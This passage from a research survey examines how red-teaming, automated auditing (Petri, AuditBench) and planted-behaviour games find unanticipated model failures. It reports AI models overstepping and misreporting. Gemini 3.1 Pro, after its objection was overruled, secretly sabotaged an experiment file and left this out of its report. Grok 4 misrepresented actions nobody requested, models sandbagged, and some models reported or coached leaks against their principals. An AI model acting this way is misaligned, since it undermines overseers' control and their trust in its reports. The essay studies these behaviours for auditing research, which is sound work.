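Attenberg and colleagues then checked whether these errors were isolated. They trained a new model on the errors the workers had found, to distinguish offensive pages that the classifier had passed from harmless pages that it had flagged. The new model did well on workers' errors it had not seen, which suggests that the errors formed coherent groups that the classifier had missed. It did poorly on errors from the random sample, so the workers and the random sample had turned up different kinds of errors. Some of the coherence may have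 come from the workers, if many of them searched for similar pages.

The researchers had specified hate speech but not which kinds, so these discoveries were new instances of a category they had already named. The new model could detect the pattern in the errors, but a person would still have had to describe it.

The later CATS4ML challenge, held in 2020, applied the idea to photographs, giving participants an incentive to find images that leading classifiers mislabelled. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that the organisers drew a set of failure modes from the 13,000 submissions. Because they identified these after the search, participants did not need a list of suspected failures. But the scoring rule required a wrong label, so an image that a classifier labelled correctly because of a shortcut would not have counted.

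### Defining failure after looking at the model

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to specify less of the scoring rule in advance. They argue that red-teaming adds little when developers can already recognise a failure automatically, because they could simply filter it out. The researchers first sample a wide range of the model's outputs. People label these outputs, and the researchers train a classifier on the labels. They then train an attacking model to write prompts whose responses the classifier marks as failures.

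The researchers used this method to look for false statements by GPT-3. They had planned to label statements as true or false by common knowledge, but after reading some outputs they added a third label, "neither", for opinions and vague or obscure claims. Of 20,000 statements, 60% were labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither.

The extra label seems to have mattered. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on an existing dataset of true and false claims. Attacks against it appeared successful because it marked 95% of the responses as false, but the responses had no apparent tendency to be false. Many were toxic or described violence without making any claim that could be true or false. The attacking model had apparently exploited a shortcut in the classifier, which treated such text as a sign of falsehood. Nobody had suggested this shortcut, and the researchers discovered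 it by reading the responses.

Attacks on the three-label classifier produced prompts about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. Few of the labelled statements were political, so this topic came from the search. The classifier marked 74% of the responses as false, compared with 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements. This is weak evidence that the responses were actually false, because many were garbled (one referred to "President Donald Trudeau") and the classifier recognised only 44% of false statements in a separate check.

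The attacking model also needed a reward for variety. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

Casper and colleagues chose falsehood as the target before they began, so exploration only refined an idea of failure they already had. They acknowledge that they did not test the method with users who have no prior idea of what failure looks like, and suggest doing so to learn whether the method can find unknown failures.

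### New attacks, familiar harms

More recent systems also reward novelty, but mostly in the attacks. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on personal AI agents, describes rewards for prompts that differ from earlier ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far each discovery is from known seeds and published attack patterns. But it measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories the search has reached, so an attack can be highly novel even if the harm it causes falls into one of those categories.

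OpenAI's automated red-teamer has the same limit. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system substantially outperformed human red-teamers at indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads take control of it. In another test, the system could choose the order in which it attacked ten new scenarios and apply what it learned in one to the next, but the goal in all ten was to steal data. The model in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) can pursue goals that were not in its training, such as producing malware, but it receives each goal as an input, and the method assumes an evaluator for that goal is available.

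In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions ranging from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a focus on a single risk with its own list of subcategories. To examine how much the instructions matter, they rewrote five real sets for each of three domains of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One attacking model used these versions to produce 22,500 attacks on five target models.

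Changing the domain named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). More detailed instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5.3% when they named a particular poison. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour, compared with 14.4% when they did not. However, the researchers did not vary the examples independently, so other differences between the five original instructions may explain this gap.

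Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed. The review supports it more directly by showing that some instructions confine the search to a single named risk, though others leave it open.

### Growing a list of a judge's biases

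Another approach uses known failures to find others. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, applied it to judge models, which choose the better of two answers. They began with seven known biases, including a preference for longer answers.

A larger "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases, without changing its conclusion. If the judge now prefers the wrong answer, it must explain its choice and then elaborate. The teacher names any bias it finds in the explanations and discards names too similar to those already on the list. To test each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate dataset to appeal to that bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate goes on the list, and the next round begins.

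The method validated between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges in up to four rounds. Rewriting answers to appeal to these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The newly named biases included preferences for unusual ideas and for conventional formatting.

But the test for a new bias is lenient. Any increase in errors counts, so a candidate with no effect could pass by chance. The test also compares the rewritten answers with the originals rather than with neutral rewrites by the same teacher, so it may partly measure how well the teacher writes.

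Many of the biases on the final lists overlap. For one judge, they include "elaboration bias", "explanation bias", "information bias", "educational bias" and "educational value bias", all of which describe a preference for more detail. This is close to the preference for length on the original list. Another entry, "numerical bias", partly describes mistakes in arithmetic.

The rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals, so the researchers cut them back to roughly their original length to check whether length explained the results. The table shows how often two judges chose the wrong answer.

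| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten answers | Rewritten and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Most of the increase in errors disappeared, but Lai and colleagues point out that errors remained above the original level, so length was not the whole explanation. Cutting off the end of an answer may also make it less convincing, so the test cannot show exactly how much length contributed.

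The weaknesses carried over to other models. The researchers used ten biases found in a very small judge to build a harder test, keeping only answer pairs that another model had judged wrongly in both orders. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs. The method can therefore find ways to mislead a judge beyond those on its starting list. It is less clear that each named bias is a separate shortcut, and the names depend on what the teacher model can recognise. For one judge, the method found 19 validated biases with a larger teacher and nine with a smaller one.

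### An auditor with 111 instructions

Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches much more freely. Its auditor model starts from a seed instruction and can play a user, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point to try another approach. According to *Petri*, a summary of the technical report, a judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception, flattery and attempts to avoid shutdown.

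In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some seeds described a scenario in detail, while others were very open. Hsiang-Jen Li (2025), in *Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri*, reproduces one in which the auditor is told only that the target has some quirk and is asked to identify it. But the judge still scores the transcript on the dimensions it has, so a shortcut that fits none of them may not stand out.

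Anthropic describes Petri as a way to explore hypotheses, which a person forms at the start of the workflow. Anthropic also warns that 111 scenarios are too few to cover many unusual cases. According to the summary of the technical report, current models struggled to invent realistic scenarios from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas.

### Reporting a company for releasing clean water

Petri's best-known result is close to a discovery of spurious reasoning. In some scenarios, the model being tested worked as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and found signs of wrongdoing among routine documents. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than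 consistently trying to prevent harm.

Whistleblowing by models was known before Petri's release. Anthropic had described it in the system card for Claude 4, its published report on that model. In May 2025, Simon Willison wrote about a public test that included a script for detecting when a model first tried to contact government agencies or the media about wrongdoing.

The researchers also planned the harmless cases. The code that Hsiang-Jen Li reproduces contains seeds about water, sugar, salt, oxygen, vitamin C, caffeine and iron. The stated purpose of each is to test whether the target can distinguish real violations from harmless activities that the company treats as a problem. The researchers therefore suspected that models might confuse the two. The result was informative because they did not know whether models would, but the auditor did not come up with the question.

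The seeds also specified the story. In the water scenario, the auditor had to include confirmation that the water was pure and messages saying that the regulator "absolutely cannot find out about this". The target's instructions told it to focus on protecting the environment. Nudging the target towards whistleblowing would have spoiled the test, so a separate score recorded whether the auditor had done this.

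Anthropic then varied the scenarios for seven models. Compared with the original scenarios of real misconduct, the variants:

- blamed middle managers instead of senior leaders;
- left out the phrases about secrecy;
- told the target to defer to the user instead of acting independently;
- replaced the misconduct with something harmless.

In the original scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score, at about 0.8 out of 1, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 0.25. Taking away the target's independence generally reduced whistleblowing most, and GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Making the activity harmless also lowered the scores, so the models responded to harm to some extent. Leaving out the secrecy phrases had the smallest effect.

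These variants resemble counterfactual tests, but they don't fully support the explanation based on story patterns. Every harmless scenario kept the secrecy phrases. A harmless scenario without them would show whether the secrecy led models to report harmless activities. Secrecy is also a legitimate reason for some suspicion, and not every scenario was clearly harmless. In the caffeine seed, for example, a company adds a stimulant to its product and hides this from health inspectors.

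The finding therefore confirms a suspicion that the researchers had written into the seeds. They did not know how the models would respond, but they had already listed the behaviour, the harmless activities and the cues of a cover-up.

### More seeds and more realistic tests

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It explains that seed writers brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, then try out drafts on a few models and revise them. A longer list makes a search more likely to reach an unfamiliar failure, but people still have to think of the situations in which it might appear.

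The new version is also designed to stop targets from recognising that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it seems unrealistic, and the researchers made the seeds more lifelike. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. However, they also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some targets missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a realistic test may therefore mean that the target did not notice the opportunity.

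Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, and Anthropic found a recurring pattern behind it by reading the transcripts. The model took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Deception and unrequested action were both on the list of dimensions, but the researchers noticed the connection between them only afterwards. The pattern is a new instance of known categories, and it shows how the model fails in more detail than a score would.

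Petri 3.0 can run a test with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining a chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An audit still starts from seed instructions and ends with scores on predefined dimensions, according to the tool's documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought of situations in which an agent might do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent at an AI company, and its manager had overruled its objection to an experiment. The experiment needed a particular file, which the model replaced with zeros. The run appeared to succeed, and the model left the change out of its report. It admitted what it had done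 only when the manager asked directly.

The model devised the method itself after the researchers set up the disagreement and gave it access to the files. In other runs it used different methods, such as inventing the expected results. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a covert change in one of 20 runs, and ten other models made none in 200 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they developed the scenario by trying versions of it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might fail in a version that nobody wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real use.

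The same research found models coaching people to disclose confidential information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected it, then coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. Coaching someone differs from contacting a regulator directly, but it is another form of a behaviour that researchers were already studying.

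In all these audits, nobody knows how many failures the auditor missed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing auditors on 56 models with planted behaviours. Missing seeds are a separate problem, which some non-adversarial searches avoid by generating their own list of candidates.

### When red-teaming finds nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cautions that finding no risks in a red-teaming exercise does not show that the risks are low. Faults often escape detection, and the results depend on the instructions given to the red-teamers. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

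Red-teaming can miss rare failures even if the judge would recognise them. If a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 independent conversations would find no failure about 90% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the lowest failure rate for which a test of a given size can provide a chosen standard of evidence for safety. That rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this limit and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

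Kaur also argues that the value of a test depends on how well it distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one, not on how many attacks succeed. If none of the seeds leads to situations where an unanticipated shortcut matters, or the judge does not count the shortcut's effects as a failure, a model with the shortcut is as likely to pass as one without it. Passing is then no evidence that the shortcut is absent, and running more tests of the same kind will not help.

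## What do tests with planted behaviours show?

When an auditor reports faults in a real model, nobody knows how many others it missed. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model, keep it secret from the auditor, and count how often the auditor finds it. They can use this success rate to compare auditors and tools, but it covers only faults that somebody thought of.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early game of this kind, in which three of four teams of researchers uncovered an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. But human teams are slow, and they can't replay the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams and tested it on 56 models rather than one.

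### AuditBench

Their benchmark, AuditBench, appeared in February 2026. All its main targets are versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most responses. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the 14 are not shortcuts in the strict sense, but the biased feedback comes close, because a person's employer is not evidence of the quality of their work.

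The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to confess. The milder method trained the model to imitate responses with any admission removed. The stricter one also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, there were 56 models in total.

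The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times per target with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
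|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of responses whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without the automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts from default seeds | 30.9% |
| Responses steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

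The best tool, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded largely because of how the researchers had planted the behaviours. It exposed the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own planted behaviour will probably reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. All four groups are the same size, so the tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

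### What Petri added and what it displaced

To test Petri, the researchers ran it on every target with 106 default seed instructions. The investigator agent could then read summaries of the 50 transcripts that Petri's judge had scored as most concerning or bizarre. On average, the agent did slightly worse with these summaries than without them, but the effect varied widely between behaviours.

One group of models deferred to users who were wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. Another group withheld information when users might harm animals, and the agent identified this in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. Petri holds long conversations, which suits deference because it often emerges over several turns. But Petri's default seed instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, where animals are unlikely to come up.

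The seeds shaped the audit even though the agent could still have asked about animals itself, as it did when it had only chat. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

### Good evidence and wrong guesses

Other tools also produced useful evidence without improving the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue raw text, it never did. When it could choose the opening words of the target's response, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The batch versions solved this by having another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

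Some tools misled the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

In other cases, agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Some targets became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy, a well-known fault, and missed the planted one. An auditor searching for unanticipated faults may make the same mistake by forcing a new observation into a category it already knows.

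The agent did best at finding the biased feedback. With chat alone, it rarely found this behaviour. When it had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, an informal counterfactual test. With the milder training against confession, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the target trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the target trained on conversations. Nobody had suggested to the agent that the user's employer might matter. But the data used to plant the behaviour was full of users who worked at Anthropic, so the cue was unusually easy to find.

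### A human who read the transcripts

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They did not train these models to conceal the sabotage. They added two benign models and used Petri to produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

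The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but the average scores did not reveal it because even the benign models often behaved erratically. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

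One useful score was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour". It isn't tied to a particular fault, so it might also draw attention to one that nobody has listed. In this game, however, the researcher knew they were looking for sabotage.

Treutlein and colleagues expect subtler sabotage, which looks like a series of honest mistakes, to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare average performance across tasks, and the researchers have not seen their automated agents do this effectively. Finding a shortcut requires the same kind of comparison.

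### False alarms

In the saboteur game, the auditor could also lose by accusing a benign model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, in which this mistake was much more likely. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on tests. The team also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers.

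After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three benign models and said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger. In a further 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, the team correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one benign model. But it also cleared the other sandbagger, which it had previously flagged, so it finished with two of the five correct.

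The most revealing false alarm was a benign model called Yew. It was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that changed nothing except its apparent size. The team put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating failed commands. The 95% may be inflated, since an accusation could win only if the stated probability was at least 90%. In a practice round, where the benign models had no odd habits, the team made no false accusations.

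AuditBench cannot measure this kind of error, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised. A successful run may contain one correct guess and nine false ones, and an overseer who received that list would still have to work out which guess was right.

### A red triangle that means "truck"

Another game, *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), planted a shortcut in the strict sense. One team trained pairs of image classifiers. For one model in each pair, the team added a small red triangle to 20% of the training images and labelled those images "truck". The two models' accuracy on ordinary images differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but the altered one classified images with the triangle as "truck" about 90% of the time. A second team received both models and had to pick out the altered one.

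The most successful method calculated small changes to an image that would make each model fail, then compared how the models responded. It picked the right model 82% of the time without hints, compared with 50% for guessing. After a hint that trucks were overrepresented in the altered training data, the team looked only at trucks, and the method was right every time. Other methods scored between 43% and 73%.

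Yet the method never recovered the triangle. An overseer would learn which model to distrust and perhaps which class was affected, but not what feature the model relied on. In practice, the overseer may also have no clean version of the model to compare with.

Hints mattered more in most of the rounds with language models. The second team needed hints about the context to discover that one model promoted a brand of detergent, and a very strong hint to discover that another had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The team succeeded without hints in one round, where the first team had put secret instructions in the model's prompt and a trick question made the model repeat them in full. Unlike most learned shortcuts, those instructions existed as text that the model could copy.

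### Shortcuts in medical answers

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic shortcuts in a language model that answers medical exam questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the model only on which option to pick, not on how to explain its choice.

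An auditing agent then examined 163 of these models. It began with ten answers that showed the bias, asked further questions, and reported whether the model's clinical reasoning was biased and, if so, how. The agent identified the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Its success rose with the share of biased answers whose written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age (a rank correlation of 0.79). Part of this correlation may reflect other differences between the three biases.

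This suggests that the agent found shortcuts largely by reading about them in the explanations. If so, it would do worst on shortcuts that the explanations leave out, such as relying on the applicant's religion in the earlier loan example. These are also the shortcuts an overseer is least likely to notice without help.

### From planted faults to natural ones

All these planted faults can be described in a sentence, and the grader needs that description to score a guess. A natural shortcut may have no such description. An X-ray classifier, for example, might rely on a mixture of contrast, posture and framing that nobody has a word for. The grader also recognises the planted fault immediately, whereas a real overseer would have to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern is a fault.

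People choose these faults too, and tend to choose ones that already worry them. Language models' training data probably includes a lot about flattery and hidden loyalties, so an agent could guess such behaviours from little evidence. The instructions in AuditBench make guessing easier still by stating that "there IS a specific quirk" and listing things that are not the quirk, such as refusals and garbled text. The model that writes the batches of prompts is also told that the behaviour is not toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety.

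Planting a behaviour can itself leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models that researchers had trained to believe false facts, and found that asking about "surprising beliefs" often exposed the planted fact, which the training documents had presented as surprising. In one round of the game with paired models, the altered model contained components that its twin lacked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a tool that exploits how such training concentrates its changes in a model's weights. A shortcut learned alongside everything else in ordinary training may leave no comparable trace.

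Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily it is found. They built 61 models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that models showed the quirk about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. Blending the quirk into the model's ordinary training data often made it harder to find, and training a second model on the first one's outputs generally made it much harder. The researchers conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current planted models as substitutes for natural ones.

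In some ways, however, planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to deny their planted behaviours, which nobody normally does with natural shortcuts. The AI Security Institute's summary of its game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, points out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which might give it away.

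A planted fault may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. An auditor may therefore miss a behaviour because it was planted too weakly, though the main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models.

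### What blind tests still measure

Despite these problems, a blind test does measure how well an auditor can search. The agent in AuditBench was not told which behaviour to look for, and had to decide what to ask, notice something odd and follow it up. An auditor needs the same skills to find a natural shortcut. Tests on identical targets can also show that one tool works better than another, at least for faults planted in that way.

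An agent's failures to find planted behaviours probably predict how it would do on natural faults better than its successes do. An agent that misses a planted behaviour even when told that one exists and given ten guesses is unlikely to find a similar natural one without that help, unless it failed because the model was trained not to confess. But a 58% success rate on AuditBench does not mean that the agent would find 58% of a model's natural shortcuts.

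Sheshadri and colleagues also found one fault in the AuditBench models that they had not deliberately planted. They had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of earlier audits for unplanned faults. In about a fifth of them, the target finished its response and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models given the stricter training against confession. The researchers traced the problem to their own data, where about 11% of the training pairs used a user's message as the response to learn from. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

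The audits had brought out this unanticipated fault. But it was a conspicuous bug rather than a shortcut, and it took a second search with a broader instruction to identify it as a fault. The scan also flagged other behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further samples. Without that check, they might have reported several faults that did not exist.

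### A fairer test

A fairer test would include clean models, as the saboteur and sandbagging games did, and penalise false accusations. The auditor would not know in advance whether a model has a fault or what kind to expect.

The faults should also arise more naturally. Researchers could leave a real confounder in the training data, much as Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates of two hospitals, then use a counterfactual test to confirm that the model relies on it. The blended training of Szablewski and colleagues moves toward this for language models. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a planted model shows the intended fault, keeps its other abilities, and resembles the original model in its outputs and internal activity. They warn that these checks only approximate realism, and that developers could satisfy them without making the model realistic.

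Graders would also need to give credit for real faults that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may find problems inherited from the original Llama model, which complicates the scoring. Their rules count such a finding as a wrong guess, although it is closer to what an overseer wants. A grader could accept the finding if a counterfactual test on fresh inputs confirmed it. Researchers could then count the unplanted faults an auditor found, but they could not calculate what share it had found, because nobody would know the total.

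## Can a search without an opponent find the same shortcuts?

Several recent methods search for natural shortcuts without an opponent. A language model suggests features that might affect a target model's decisions, and a program tests each suggestion. If these methods can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, an opponent isn't necessary for discovering them, and the remaining question is what an opponent adds.

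### Thirty applications and a list of guesses

The search by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found the religious bias in loan decisions, begins with 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, or 1,500 university applications. A program sorts these inputs into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads the 30 inputs, but not the target's decisions, and lists features that might sway a decision. For each feature, o3 writes one instruction for adding the feature to an application and another for removing it.

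For loans, o3 made 256 suggestions. Merging duplicates and discarding features that the edits could not isolate left 152.

The program then drops any feature that the target cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to unaltered applications. For each remaining feature, another model writes 200 applications in two versions, with and without the feature, and the target decides on both. The program drops features that the target cites more than 30% of the time when its decision flips between versions. It also drops features whose effect has almost no chance of becoming significant, then tests the rest on more applications. When GPT-4.1 screened résumés, the program started this process with 90 features. It dropped 14 because the model cited them too often in its ordinary responses, 45 because the model cited them too often when its decision flipped, and 25 because they had no significant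 effect, which left six.

One feature found in the loan task was a formal tone. In one example, an applicant with an income of $197,930 wanted a loan for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded version of the application, calling the holiday a "significant red flag", but approved a formal version and judged the risk very low. Across 1,490 applications, formal wording raised the approval rate by 4.4 percentage points, and the model cited tone in only 2.4% of the responses where its decision had flipped.

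The example also shows how hard it is to change only one feature. The casual applicant wants to "just relax", while the formal one describes a much-needed break with the family, so some of the difference may come from the mention of family rather than the tone.

### Mostly familiar biases

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models. The table shows how many of them had each kind of bias without citing it.

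| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability: 1 |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | English proficiency: 3; formal tone: 2 |
| Admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The researchers count 52 detections because they tested some biases in several ways, for example by changing either a pronoun or a first name. Of these, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and six concern the three other features. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points.

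For 17 of the 52 detections, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because the intervals seem to ignore the pairing of the two versions. For example, the effect of religion would arise by chance less than once in a million tests, yet its interval almost reaches zero.

The instructions to o3 help explain why familiar biases dominate. o3 was told to imagine how a malicious or biased person might decide, and to look for factors that should not matter, such as "protected attributes". This gave the search a hint toward gender and race, so those findings are closer to new instances of a category named in advance. The instructions did not mention tone or language.

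A single run can also miss real effects. When the researchers ran the loan search five times on one model, the search found a gender bias every time, biases related to English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a preference for minority ethnicity only twice.

The rule about cited features removes some findings that an overseer might want. In a follow-up test on hiring, flawless English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects. The search discarded this result because the model cited English in 79% of its responses. A model that mentions an applicant's race and calls it irrelevant also counts as having cited race, even if race affects its decision.

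### Catching a model that hides its bias

To test whether the search could catch a known bias, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants with a particular feature. In 40 cases, they told the model to keep the bias out of its written reasoning and warned it that a detection system would read its response. The search detected 34 of these 40 biases (85%) and always identified the direction correctly. In another 40 cases, the model had to state its bias openly, and the search correctly excluded all of them.

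The result is encouraging because a counterfactual test does not depend on the target's honesty. But the researchers chose the secret biases from features that the search had already proposed. The experiment therefore shows that the search can confirm a suspicion about a model that conceals its reasons. It provides little evidence about whether o3 would have proposed the feature, which the search depends on. In all six failures, the feature's effect was significant, but the model that checks for cited features misclassified the target as having mentioned the feature.

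### Shortcuts written as short programs

Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write each suspected shortcut as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. One program might check whether a sentence contains "never". They give the model training examples in small batches, without labels. A second model checks whether each program matches its description, and the first model rewrites any that don't.

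The rules then run on 5,000 examples divided into two parts, and a rule must correlate with the same label in both. The next step uses examples that match the rule but have a different correct label. If the classifier still predicts the correlated label unusually often on these examples, the rule moves on to a counterfactual test. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. Rerunning the rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model checks that the meaning is the same. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its confidence in the correlated label falls significantly, by more than 3 percentage points. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

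This method produced the ten MNLI patterns discussed earlier. The BERT classifier relied on nine of them and the RoBERTa classifier on six. The patterns included word overlap between the two sentences, negation and hypothesis length, which were all already known. The researchers chose these classifiers because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one used. The result therefore shows that the method can recover known shortcuts, which is the purpose of such a test.

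In each of two film-review datasets, the method found ten words or patterns that correlated strongly with positive or negative labels. The counterfactual step had enough examples to test 13 of these, and it found that the classifier relied on none of them. A search that used only correlations would have reported them as shortcuts.

Ravuru and Srivastava then tested the method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless and tagged for mentions of eight identity groups. Without seeing these tags, the method found rules that covered every group except "male" and "female". It also found three features outside the list: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of words such as "you". Derogatory language is arguably a valid reason to call a comment toxic. The other two are more likely to be shortcuts, but their absence from this list does not show that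 nobody had suspected them.

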